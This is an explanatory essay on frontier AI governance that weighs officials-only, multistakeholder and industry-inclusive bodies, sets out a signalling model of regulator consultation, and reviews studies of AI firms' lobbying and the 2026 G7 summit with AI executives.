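# Who should decide on frontier AI: a small circle of officials, a wider public, or bodies that include the dominant firms

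## Who could govern frontier AI, and what a seat in decisions means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build these models also advise governments on how to regulate them, and sometimes help write or sign the rules. Governments, researchers and campaigners disagree about how far that involvement should go and who else should have a say.

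In June 2026 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, held a working lunch on AI with company heads. The Associated Press listed the guests that morning in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A former official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, objected in IPS Journal that apart from the member states only one speaker, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came from outside the industry, and that nobody spoke for civil society. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complained more broadly that a handful of executives and officials settle these matters in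 private and that voters cannot hold any of them to account.

### How many decide, and whether the firms are among them

Austin objects both to the executives' involvement and to how few people decide, and these problems call for different remedies. Governments can exclude the executives, but that leaves the decisions to a handful of officials. If governments instead invite many more people, the companies may well join too, better staffed and better funded than anyone else there. Settling how many people decide therefore doesn't settle whether the dominant firms (the few companies that build frontier AI or control the computing it needs) are among them, or vice versa.

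The two questions give four combinations, each with a real example. Here, a firm counts as "in" if it drafts, signs or votes, and as "out" if it only supplies information or answers a consultation.

| | Dominant firms out | Dominant firms in |
|---|---|---|
| Few deciders | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| Many deciders | Council of Europe treaty on AI | ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names |

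In the Basel Committee, bank supervisors and central bankers agree on standards for banks. When the Committee considered changing how its rules for the largest banks treat cross-border exposures within the European banking union, it "agreed to consult," so the officials chose the proposal and when to ask about it. A small group also decided the White House accord of September 2026, but that group included the heads of the largest AI companies, who signed it along with President Trump. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions under the accord.

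Both examples with many deciders come from Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, let companies and civil society groups send written comments on its AI treaty and attend plenary sessions, but only the states negotiated the text. ICANN lets companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part in its work without going through a government. "Many" therefore means many states at the Council of Europe and many kinds of participant at ICANN. A treaty among dozens of governments may involve the public no more than a committee of supervisors does.

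### Five kinds of seat

A seat is a recognised part in making a rule. There are five kinds, in rising order of power:

- Giving information. Altman and Amodei had this seat at the Security Council: they told the members what they knew and feared, and decided nothing.
- Being consulted. The deciders put a plan to outsiders and read the answers, as the European Union did with companies and others when it prepared its AI Act.
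- Drafting. The participant helps to write the text. Under the White House accord the companies may meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.
- Co-signing. The participant puts its name to an agreement next to a government's, as the companies did on the accord itself.
- Deciding, by vote or by veto. Countries in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of one another by consensus minus one, so a country can vote on its own assessment but cannot stop it alone.

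People who argue about giving AI companies "a seat at the table" seldom say whether they mean providing information, being consulted, co-signing or holding a veto. A company that provides information or answers a consultation can make its case, but the deciders can ignore it, whereas a company with a veto can block the rule. Co-signing lies somewhere between, since a company can stay out of an agreement by refusing to sign but cannot stop a legislature from passing a law on the same subject. High attendance is also weak evidence of influence. Governments accredited more than 200 civil society groups, academics and companies as observers for the UN Cybercrime Convention, and Global Partners Digital found that these observers had little opportunity to shape the substance.

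A government can also have a hearing without a veto. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. It proposes requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI would report its findings and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

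Under OpenAI's plan, the government is consulted on whether a model is released to the public, but the company decides. OpenAI argued that a new institution needs time to build competence and that a single gatekeeper would be a weak basis for testing. It also wanted enforceable penalties for companies that break their reporting and safety obligations, and Congress would remain free to pass stricter laws.

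### Types of body, and what capture means

In a multilateral body, states are the members and take the decisions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is an example, although it also admits companies to some of its work. In a multistakeholder body, firms, civil society and experts take part alongside governments. In an officials-only body, a small group of regulators or diplomats decides alone but may consult others.

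These labels describe who belongs to a body, but they can mislead about who has influence over it. According to Global Partners Digital, outsiders can reach a multilateral body through channels the institution opens or through their own government. Members of Britain's Multistakeholder Internet Governance Group, which includes industry, regularly join British delegations, so a company employee may sit with a government delegation in a meeting where only states vote.

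Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement favour the regulated industry's interests over the public's. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, gives the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, as a classic case because it never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. Lax rules are the more familiar form of capture, but here the existing airlines gained from strict rules that kept competitors out.

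Critics of the AI companies fear both forms of regulatory capture, through light rules and through heavy ones. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it has designed it, and cites Altman's preference for a lighter touch. The Townhall columnist worries about heavier rules, because outside audits cost much the same whatever a company's size, so a large developer can easily afford them and a start-up may not. He quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who called a plan by Amodei for companies to slow down together a possible "bid for regulatory capture". A rule's strictness is therefore poor evidence of whether the industry has captured it. To judge that, one has to ask who gains from the rule and whether the public would have wanted it anyway.

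### The dominant firms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, are the three companies at the centre of most of the disputes in 2026. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models, and Nvidia designs the chips on which most of the industry trains them. Economists and regulators would call these companies incumbents. Chinese AI companies have a different relationship with their government. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman (2023) and the political scientist Ian Bremmer described China as having integrated its technology companies into the state.

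These firms' position comes partly from the models themselves. Suleyman and Bremmer wrote that a handful of companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building. Their lead over everyone else may be short, though. The Townhall columnist estimates that Meta's open models, which others can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones.

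Computing is harder to copy. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, traces the industry's power to cloud infrastructure, data and labour, and argues that the push towards ever larger models increases demand for resources only the biggest technology companies can supply. Even a public evaluator may need to rely on them. OpenAI lists agreements with commercial providers as one way CAISI could get the classified computing it needs.

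The firms' finances differ widely. According to the Townhall columnist, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, while OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. He openly criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI and gives no sources for these figures, but the contrast matters to the argument about capture, because a company that depends on investors' money needs protection from rivals more than one that can fund itself. On staffing, Myers West argues that the companies have shaped careers in AI research, and what earns prestige at its conferences, for over a decade. OpenAI's own plan would have CAISI recruit under special hiring rules so that it can offer competitive pay, which gives some indication of how far government pay lags.

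A state can still restrict what these firms do. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company complied by suspending access for all its customers. Governments outside the United States have no such power over Anthropic, and the episode made several of them nervous about depending on the company.

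### Four positions

The case for leaving decisions to officials starts with enforcement. Bank supervisors who agree on a standard in Basel can apply it at home because, as the former OECD official writes, they hold roughly the same mandate in each country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* makes a similar point about the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards were formally voluntary, but a country that ignored them risked being blacklisted in the financial markets. Small groups of governments have also built institutions quickly in a crisis, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But AI has no equivalent of the bank supervisor, as the former OECD official concedes. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the official writes that those ministries cannot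 investigate or punish companies.

The argument for keeping the firms out rests on conflict of interest. A company that will bear the cost of a rule has a reason to weaken it, whatever its executives believe about the public good. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that AI companies should be subject to regulation and should not write it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio made a related argument to the Security Council, that the companies claim to be trapped in a race they created through their own choices. If he is right, a company's account of what is feasible partly reflects what it prefers. An exclusion rule would formalize this position by limiting or forbidding an industry's part in making policy about itself. Hauser would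 still have the government collect as much information from the companies as it can.

Supporters of including the firms reply that nobody else knows enough. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant that industry has distinct knowledge of what models can do and how well tests of them work, and that rules written without it could fail or cause harm. This is a good reason to have companies inform and advise regulators, but a much weaker one to let them draft rules or vote, since a regulator can learn from a company without letting it write the rules. Suleyman and Bremmer go further and want the companies to sign international agreements. They argue that any structure that excludes those who control the technology will fail, whereas companies that sign an agreement are bound by it. They would still reserve a final veto for states and guard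 against capture. Suleyman was leading an AI company, Inflection AI, when the essay appeared.

Advocates of wider participation argue that how much risk a society should accept for AI's benefits is mainly a question of values, on which engineers have no special standing. TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"* reports that Altman made nearly the same point to the G7 leaders, saying that technologists know about AI but have no "special wisdom about humanity". Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls are evidence that policy has drifted from what people want, but they don't show which body would correct this. Consultation alone may not be enough. The UN's Global Digital Compact began with wide consultations, and many participants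 felt that the final text did not fully reflect what they had said.

These positions partly overlap. Hauser accepts information from companies, and Suleyman and Bremmer want trade unions and ethicists to take part as well as developers. They disagree mainly about who should do the drafting, co-signing and deciding.

### Five questions for each case

The arrangements that governments have tried differ in name and setting, so the same five questions apply to each.

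1. Who decided? The people who spoke, or who appear in the photograph, may not be the people who had a vote.
2. What seat did the firms have: informing, consulted, drafting, co-signing or deciding?
3. Who else had a hearing? Smaller companies, independent scientists, civil society and governments without a frontier developer of their own all have interests that the incumbents do not share.
4. What did the deciders adopt? A law, a voluntary code and a closing statement can contain the same sentence and have quite different effects.
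5. Who can enforce it, and against whom?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Austin argues that FINRA works because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, whereas the new authority has no such overseer. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar self-regulatory body in April, but included federal supervision in the design.

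## Why regulators consult AI firms, and how the firms gain influence

Companies that propose to regulate themselves, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their Standards Authority, can rightly say that they know more about their models than regulators do. A developer has trained the model, run the internal tests and watched customers use it, whereas a regulator mostly knows what the developer has handed over. The developer also tends to want a laxer rule than the public would choose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely. George Stigler, the economist who formalized the theory of capture, thought that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it.

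A regulator in this position can decide alone, consult the firm before deciding, or let the firm decide. Economists have compared these options since the early 1980s, and consulting the firm helps less than one might expect.

### A model of consultation

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who reports to a less informed receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. In a simple version, the firm is the sender and the regulator is the receiver. Possible rules lie on a line from 0, the strictest, to 1, the laxest. The right rule for the public, r, depends on how dangerous the AI model is. The firm knows r, but the regulator knows only that r is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

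The regulator wants to adopt r, and the firm wants r + b, where b measures the conflict of interest between them. The regulator's loss is the squared distance between the rule it adopts and r, so a rule that always missed by 0.2 would cost 0.04. These are the expected losses for a small, a medium and a large conflict:

| What the regulator does | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the firm | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
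| Consults the firm, then decides | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Lets the firm decide | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Lets the firm decide below a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

In the first row, the regulator ignores the firm and does best to adopt ½ every time, so the average loss is the mean squared distance of r from ½, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. In the third row, the firm has full control and always adopts r + b, even where that is above 1, so the loss is always b².

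Consulting is more complicated, because the regulator knows that the firm will slant its report. If the regulator believed exact figures, the firm would report r + b. The regulator would learn to subtract b, the firm would add more, and so on, until exact figures conveyed no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the firm can credibly report only which of several intervals r falls in. The regulator then adopts the middle of that interval.

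For the firm to report honestly, it must be indifferent when r lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals. Its own favourite, r + b, must then lie halfway between the two rules on offer, and this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length w, their lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That gives three intervals for b = 0.05, two for b = 0.2 and one for b = 0.3. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the expected loss, because r falls in it with probability L and then lies an average squared distance of L²/12 from its middle. The total is

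1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With b = 0.2, for example, the intervals run from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, and the regulator adopts either 0.05 or 0.55. When r is exactly 0.1, the firm would like 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both. So the firm admits that its model needs a strict rule only when r is in the lowest tenth of the line. The regulator can believe that admission and learns from it fairly precisely where r is, but it learns very little when the firm says a strict rule is unnecessary, because r could then be anywhere in the other nine tenths. With b = 0.3 there is a single interval, the whole line, and consulting the firm is no more useful than ignoring it.

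The second row assumes that both sides settle on the largest possible number of intervals. They could settle on fewer, or on none, in which case the regulator ignores whatever the firm says. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the firm learns r, both sides expect to do best with the largest number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

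In the last row, the regulator announces a limit in advance and lets the firm choose any rule up to it. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980) is an early analysis of how much freedom to give an informed agent. With the ceiling at 1 − b, the firm gets its favourite rule as long as r is below 1 − 2b, and the regulator's loss is b². Above that point the ceiling binds and the rule stays at 1 − b, while r lies in an interval of length 2b centred on 1 − b. Combining the two ranges gives an average loss of b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, or b² − 4b³/3. No other ceiling does better, because 1 − b is the regulator's best guess about r when the ceiling binds. At b = ½ the ceiling is ½ and the firm always runs into it, so the regulator might as well ignore the firm.

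### Why asking first does so badly

Plain consultation is never better than both letting the firm decide and ignoring it, whatever the value of b. When the firm's report conveys anything, N is at least 2, and the regulator's loss from consulting is at least b² + 1/(12N²), compared with b² if it lets the firm decide. When b is 0.25 or more, the report conveys nothing, so consulting the firm is no better than ignoring it. Ignoring the firm is better than letting it decide only when b² exceeds 1/12, which means b is above 0.289.

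A regulator that consults a firm gets only an imprecise account of what the firm knows. Delegating the decision uses all of the firm's knowledge, but the result is consistently laxer than the regulator would like. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a decision-maker does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In some cases it does best to hand control to an intermediary. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A ceiling differs from such a veto because the regulator sets it beforehand and doesn't reopen the firm's choice.

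This is an argument for limited delegation, and it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A firm with full control errs only by making rules too lax, while a regulator who guesses can err either way. Squared error counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it makes delegation look better than it is if a rule that is too lax does more harm than one that is too strict by the same amount, as many people believe of frontier AI. A ceiling also requires a regulator who can set the limit and hold to it under pressure.

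The formal model assumes a continuous range of possible rules, but a decision about whether to release an AI model may be a yes or no. The firm can then give only two useful pieces of advice, "release" or "don't release", and a regulator who follows that advice has in effect let the firm decide.

Another assumption is that the firm already knows r. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, instead covers experts who choose what to find out. An expert with full control learns what is best for himself and acts on it. If he only advises, he knows the decision-maker will discount self-serving research, and in some settings this leads him to gather information equally useful to both. A developer that expects to need to persuade a regulator may therefore study risks it would otherwise ignore, which counts in favour of consulting developers.

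### When claims can be checked

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator hears from one firm, knows how far the firm's preferred policy is from its own, and cannot check anything the firm reports. AI regulators could consult several firms and check some of what they report, but they can't rely on knowing how far each firm's preferred policy is from their own.

Suppose that an evaluator who is outside the developer and doesn't answer to it for the findings measures r with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the regulator adopts the reading. The expected loss is 0.01, about a third of the lowest loss in the table for b = 0.2, and the regulator needn't trust the firm at all. For b = 0.05, the evaluator would have to bring its error below about 0.05 to do better than a firm choosing under a ceiling. The closer the developer's interests are to the public's, the more accurate a public testing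 body has to be to improve on the firm's choice.

Testing also limits what a firm can hide. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates research in Crawford and Sobel's tradition from models in which the informed side can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the second kind, the firm with the safest AI model publishes its test results because it gains from being known as safe. The regulator then knows that every silent firm has a less safe model, so the firm with the next safest publishes too, and this continues until only the firm with the most dangerous model has not published. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied this reasoning to decision-makers who depend on interested parties in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The reasoning holds only if the regulator knows that the evidence exists, can verify it, and is prepared to assume the worst about a firm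 that stays silent.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found that consulting a second expert always helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. A regulator that hears from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore learn little more than it would from one of them on any point where all three want a laxer rule. It could learn more from a company that would gain from stricter treatment of its rivals, or from a public-interest group.

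A regulator can't find b in a firm's accounts, and a wrong estimate increases its loss. If it assumes b = 0.05 and sets the ceiling at 0.95 when b is actually 0.3, it loses 0.068 instead of 0.054. If it assumes b = 0.3 and sets the ceiling at 0.7 when b is actually 0.05, it loses 0.011 instead of 0.0023. AI companies' public statements are a poor guide to b. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that many companies support regulation of general-purpose AI in public but are much less supportive in private.

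### Influence on what regulators want

In the model, the regulator already knows its aim and lacks only a fact. Companies can also influence the aim itself, and this most worried the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, followed by advocacy (direct contact with policymakers, 13); influence over academic research (10); information management (the selective release or withholding of facts, 9); the status of executives and engineers (7); and influence over the media (7).

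Companies set the agenda in several ways. They told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They held workshops on which risks deserved attention, and published policies for their own conduct that lawmakers then took as a starting point. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue over technical details. He compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which has far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce more. A researcher at a British think tank added that this focus on detail turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into one for specialists.

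Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence caused it to go against the public interest. By that standard, most of the people they interviewed thought that American policy on general-purpose AI had not been captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Most of them feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it explained much at the time. One said that developers had yet to make their products profitable, and the other said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out.

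These are the views of a small group, given before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The researchers chose the interviewees for their expertise and through personal referrals, and invited nobody who then worked for a company developing such models. They also showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The count of 15 out of 17 shows that most of these experts shared the concern, but it doesn't measure how much the agenda-setting changed policy.

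Later research found the same arguments in news coverage. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms fell under influence on public discourse and knowledge, and under what they call "elusion of law", such as disregarding copyright or privacy law or interpreting it contentiously. Forty-nine articles contained an argument used to justify industry influence. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 and complaints about red tape in 15. Governments also used such arguments, most often the one about competitiveness.

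Seven researchers built the list of mechanisms over ten months of weekly meetings. Two of them then coded each article separately and often disagreed about which mechanisms it contained. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

The list is also broad, including hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and playing down risks, whether or not policy changed as a result. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, many of the 249 instances would be attempts at influence and not capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. A comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likewise rules out drawing a causal link between attempts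 at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

### Lobbying, jobs and election money

The choice of articles had a large effect on what Birhane and colleagues found about lobbying. Of their 100 articles, 25 were ones the researchers had shared with one another, all about regulation and attempts to capture it. The other 75 came from Reuters. The team collected 24,629 search results from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, kept Reuters stories whose titles contained words such as "regulation", "antitrust" or the names of large companies, and sampled from those that remained relevant. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had shared and in 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry, appeared in 24% and 5%.

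Both figures could be misleading. Researchers who study capture will remember and share stories about lobbying, which pushes the 40% up. A news agency covering a summit reports speeches, lawsuits and announcements but seldom private meetings with ministers, which pushes the 3% down. News coverage can confirm that companies use a method, but counting articles can't establish how often they use it or whether it matters more than other methods.

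Official records give a better idea of the scale of lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. In Brussels that year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with companies or their associations. One interviewee thought registers of meetings did only a little to restrain influence, and most doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

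Influence through jobs is harder to count. Of the ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues found, six were American, three British and one French. In four of them, an official still held a stake in a company while in office. The French case is probably that of Cédric O, a former digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of the experts in the 2024 interviews independently raised his lobbying for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. A think-tank expert expected moves from government to industry to multiply once rules existed, because companies would want the connections of the people who had written the first ones.

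Only four interviewees in early 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, though a fifth expected them to become one. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had by then announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections. They also cite press reports of a new super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections, whose founders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Even a full record of what they spend wouldn't show what legislators did differently because of it. Such money can also influence lawmakers without any contact with them, if they expect that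 a vote for regulation will bring a well-funded opponent.

### The evidence firms put in writing

American agencies that plan a rule must normally publish the proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. This process gives firms a consultative role and leaves a public record. One would also expect firms to use their greater knowledge here, for instance by overwhelming an agency with technical material that only they can interpret. Legal scholars call this tactic information capture.

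Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and tested its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared the types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

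Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites. On this evidence, companies aren't flooding the AI consultations with documents. Only one expert in the 2024 interviews mentioned information overload.

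Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. Officials who count only the comments from named AI developers will miss part of the industry's effort.

About half of the businesses' comments cited something the company had produced, but other organisations cited their own work just as often. Among the 779 organisations whose self-citations the researchers analysed, 38 accounted for 55% of the total, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, which does not support the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses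 most often refer to their own research. However, nearly two thirds of the businesses' references to their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

Citations are a rough measure of evidence. A company that describes its own test results in the text without a footnote scores zero, although those results may be what the agency most needs. The researchers also left out spreadsheets and most additional attachments, where a firm could have put its data. The study does not cover what agencies did with the comments, and many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

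Earlier studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues are mixed on that last point. Some found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect a rule against legal challenge, so a firm can get a detailed reply without changing the rule.

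### Channels that would survive exclusion

If a government barred the dominant firms from drafting, signing and voting, and also stopped consulting them, it would directly close only part of one of the six channels of influence that the interviewees in 2024 named most often.

| Channel | Interviews naming it | After the firms lose their seats |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Continues through speeches, events and the companies' published policies |
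| Advocacy | 13 | Formal meetings end; dinners and trade associations remain unless the rule covers them |
| Influence over research | 10 | Continues through grants, joint posts and access to computing |
| Information management | 9 | Becomes easier, since nobody is asking the firm questions |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 | Mostly continues |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Continues |

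Election spending, the hiring of former officials, and pressure from outside the process, such as a company's threat to withhold its services from a country, would also continue. Closing these channels requires other measures: limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving office, public funding for research, disclosure of gifts, and staff who can test a company's claims themselves.

The model gives a rough estimate of the public's loss if years of agenda-setting have moved the regulator's own aim 0.2 towards laxness. If the regulator then excludes the firm, it will adopt 0.7 every time instead of 0.5, and the public's expected loss rises to 0.123, more than any figure in the table. If it consults a firm whose b is also 0.2, the two want the same thing, so the firm reports honestly and the public loses 0.04. The consultation would appear to go well, with frank exchanges and no disputes,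 because the regulator already shared the firm's aim. A good working relationship is therefore weak evidence that the public is getting the rule it wants.

Excluding firms from drafting would still have some effect. Drafting gives a firm control over definitions and exemptions, while a firm outside the drafting group has to persuade someone in it. The experts who discussed the AI Act described companies seeking a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. An official at a European think tank put the greatest weight on the period before any draft exists, when the basic approach is still open and the most powerful companies may already be involved. A ban that began with the formal consultation would come too late to prevent that early involvement.

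### What the firms know that regulators need

Although Wei and colleagues worry about capture, they call industry participation essential because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view inside the companies. Several of their interviewees had seen this work. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had spent their careers fighting cybercrime. The staffer said they offered really useful information, mixed with points that suited the company. An expert at a research organisation said that companies may want rules that work, since badly designed rules hurt business too. Another interviewee believed that some companies sincerely put public health and safety first.

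In the model, ignoring the firm is the worst of the four choices when b is 0.05 or 0.2, but full delegation is worse when b is 0.3. Setting a ceiling and letting the firm choose below it is better than ignoring the firm whenever b is below ½. Bank supervisors do something similar when they let banks use their own risk models within limits. The benefit comes entirely from what the firm knows, so it shrinks as the regulator becomes able to find out the same things independently.

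A regulator that needs a firm's evidence can require test results, incident reports and access to the model by law, and have an independent evaluator repeat the most important tests, so that the firm doesn't choose which information to supply. Government needs its own engineers for this, but the former staffer pointed out that congressional offices with more technical expertise become somewhat less likely to back the most extreme regulation. Wei and colleagues read this as a possible effect of industry-funded staff on the agenda, but it could equally be the result of understanding the technology better. Knowing who pays those engineers, and where they expect to work next, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

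## Company heads and heads of government: the 2026 G7 summit and the White House accord

### The lunch in Évian

G7 leaders had a two-hour meal with the heads of AI companies on 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit at Évian-les-Bains in France. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the French invitation to the executives unprecedented. The guests included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, along with executives from Meta, Salesforce and the French developer Mistral. The Associated Press also listed the heads of smaller AI companies from Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, so at least one company from every G7 country attended. Neither list includes a civil society group or an independent scientist.

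The press stayed outside, but an Axios reporter confirmed the main remarks, which appear in Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026). Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial analysis of their risks and help countries cooperate. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He and Amodei also proposed a US-led coalition to write global rules, according to Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026). Canada supported the idea, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

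Common rules would spare these companies from satisfying a different regulator in each country. Several of the leaders worried more about losing access to the models, which had happened days earlier under the Trump administration's order against Anthropic. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American developers would suffer too if their government could switch off a model overnight. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, thought it would be a mistake to learn nothing from the episode, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. An American-led standards body would not limit Washington's power to cut off other countries' access.

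The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit. In one, on children's online safety, they called for age-appropriate chatbots, joint action against AI-generated child abuse material, and compatible rules across advanced economies. The lunch ended without a regulatory announcement or formal commitment. Tanner and colleagues add that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing reporting framework for AI developers, although an update had come out as recently as May.

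The executives' role in Évian was therefore to inform the leaders, and they also had private access to them. Altman met many of the leaders separately. An informing role can still shape the agenda. Within two weeks, a prominent former regulator was treating the companies' proposal as the text to amend.

### Wheeler's two conditions

That former regulator was Tom Wheeler, who once chaired the Federal Communications Commission. In a Brookings commentary, he advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer with changes. He called the proposal "obviously self-serving", since it would spare the companies a patchwork of national rules, but he thought standards could do more than the companies intended.

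Most industry standards are technical. AI companies already cooperate, for example, on a protocol for connecting models to outside tools. Wheeler wants a second set of standards for how the companies treat the people and businesses that depend on them. These might require a company to let outside developers connect to its models, share access to computing power, and accept audits of its conduct.

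His first condition is that governments and civil society help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process. His second is that someone can enforce them, as national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's capital rules. If the G7 settled for voluntary technical standards, he argues, the companies would get the uniform rules they want and the governments would only appear to have acted. Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google and Meta, though neither would have much reason to welcome the behavioural standards.

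Wheeler doesn't specify who would punish a company that broke a standard. The obvious sanction is to bar its models from G7 markets, which governments could do without the company's consent. The United States could credibly threaten this. For the other six members to do so, they would have to be willing to go without the most capable American models, and their leaders had just complained in Évian about how vulnerable that would leave them.

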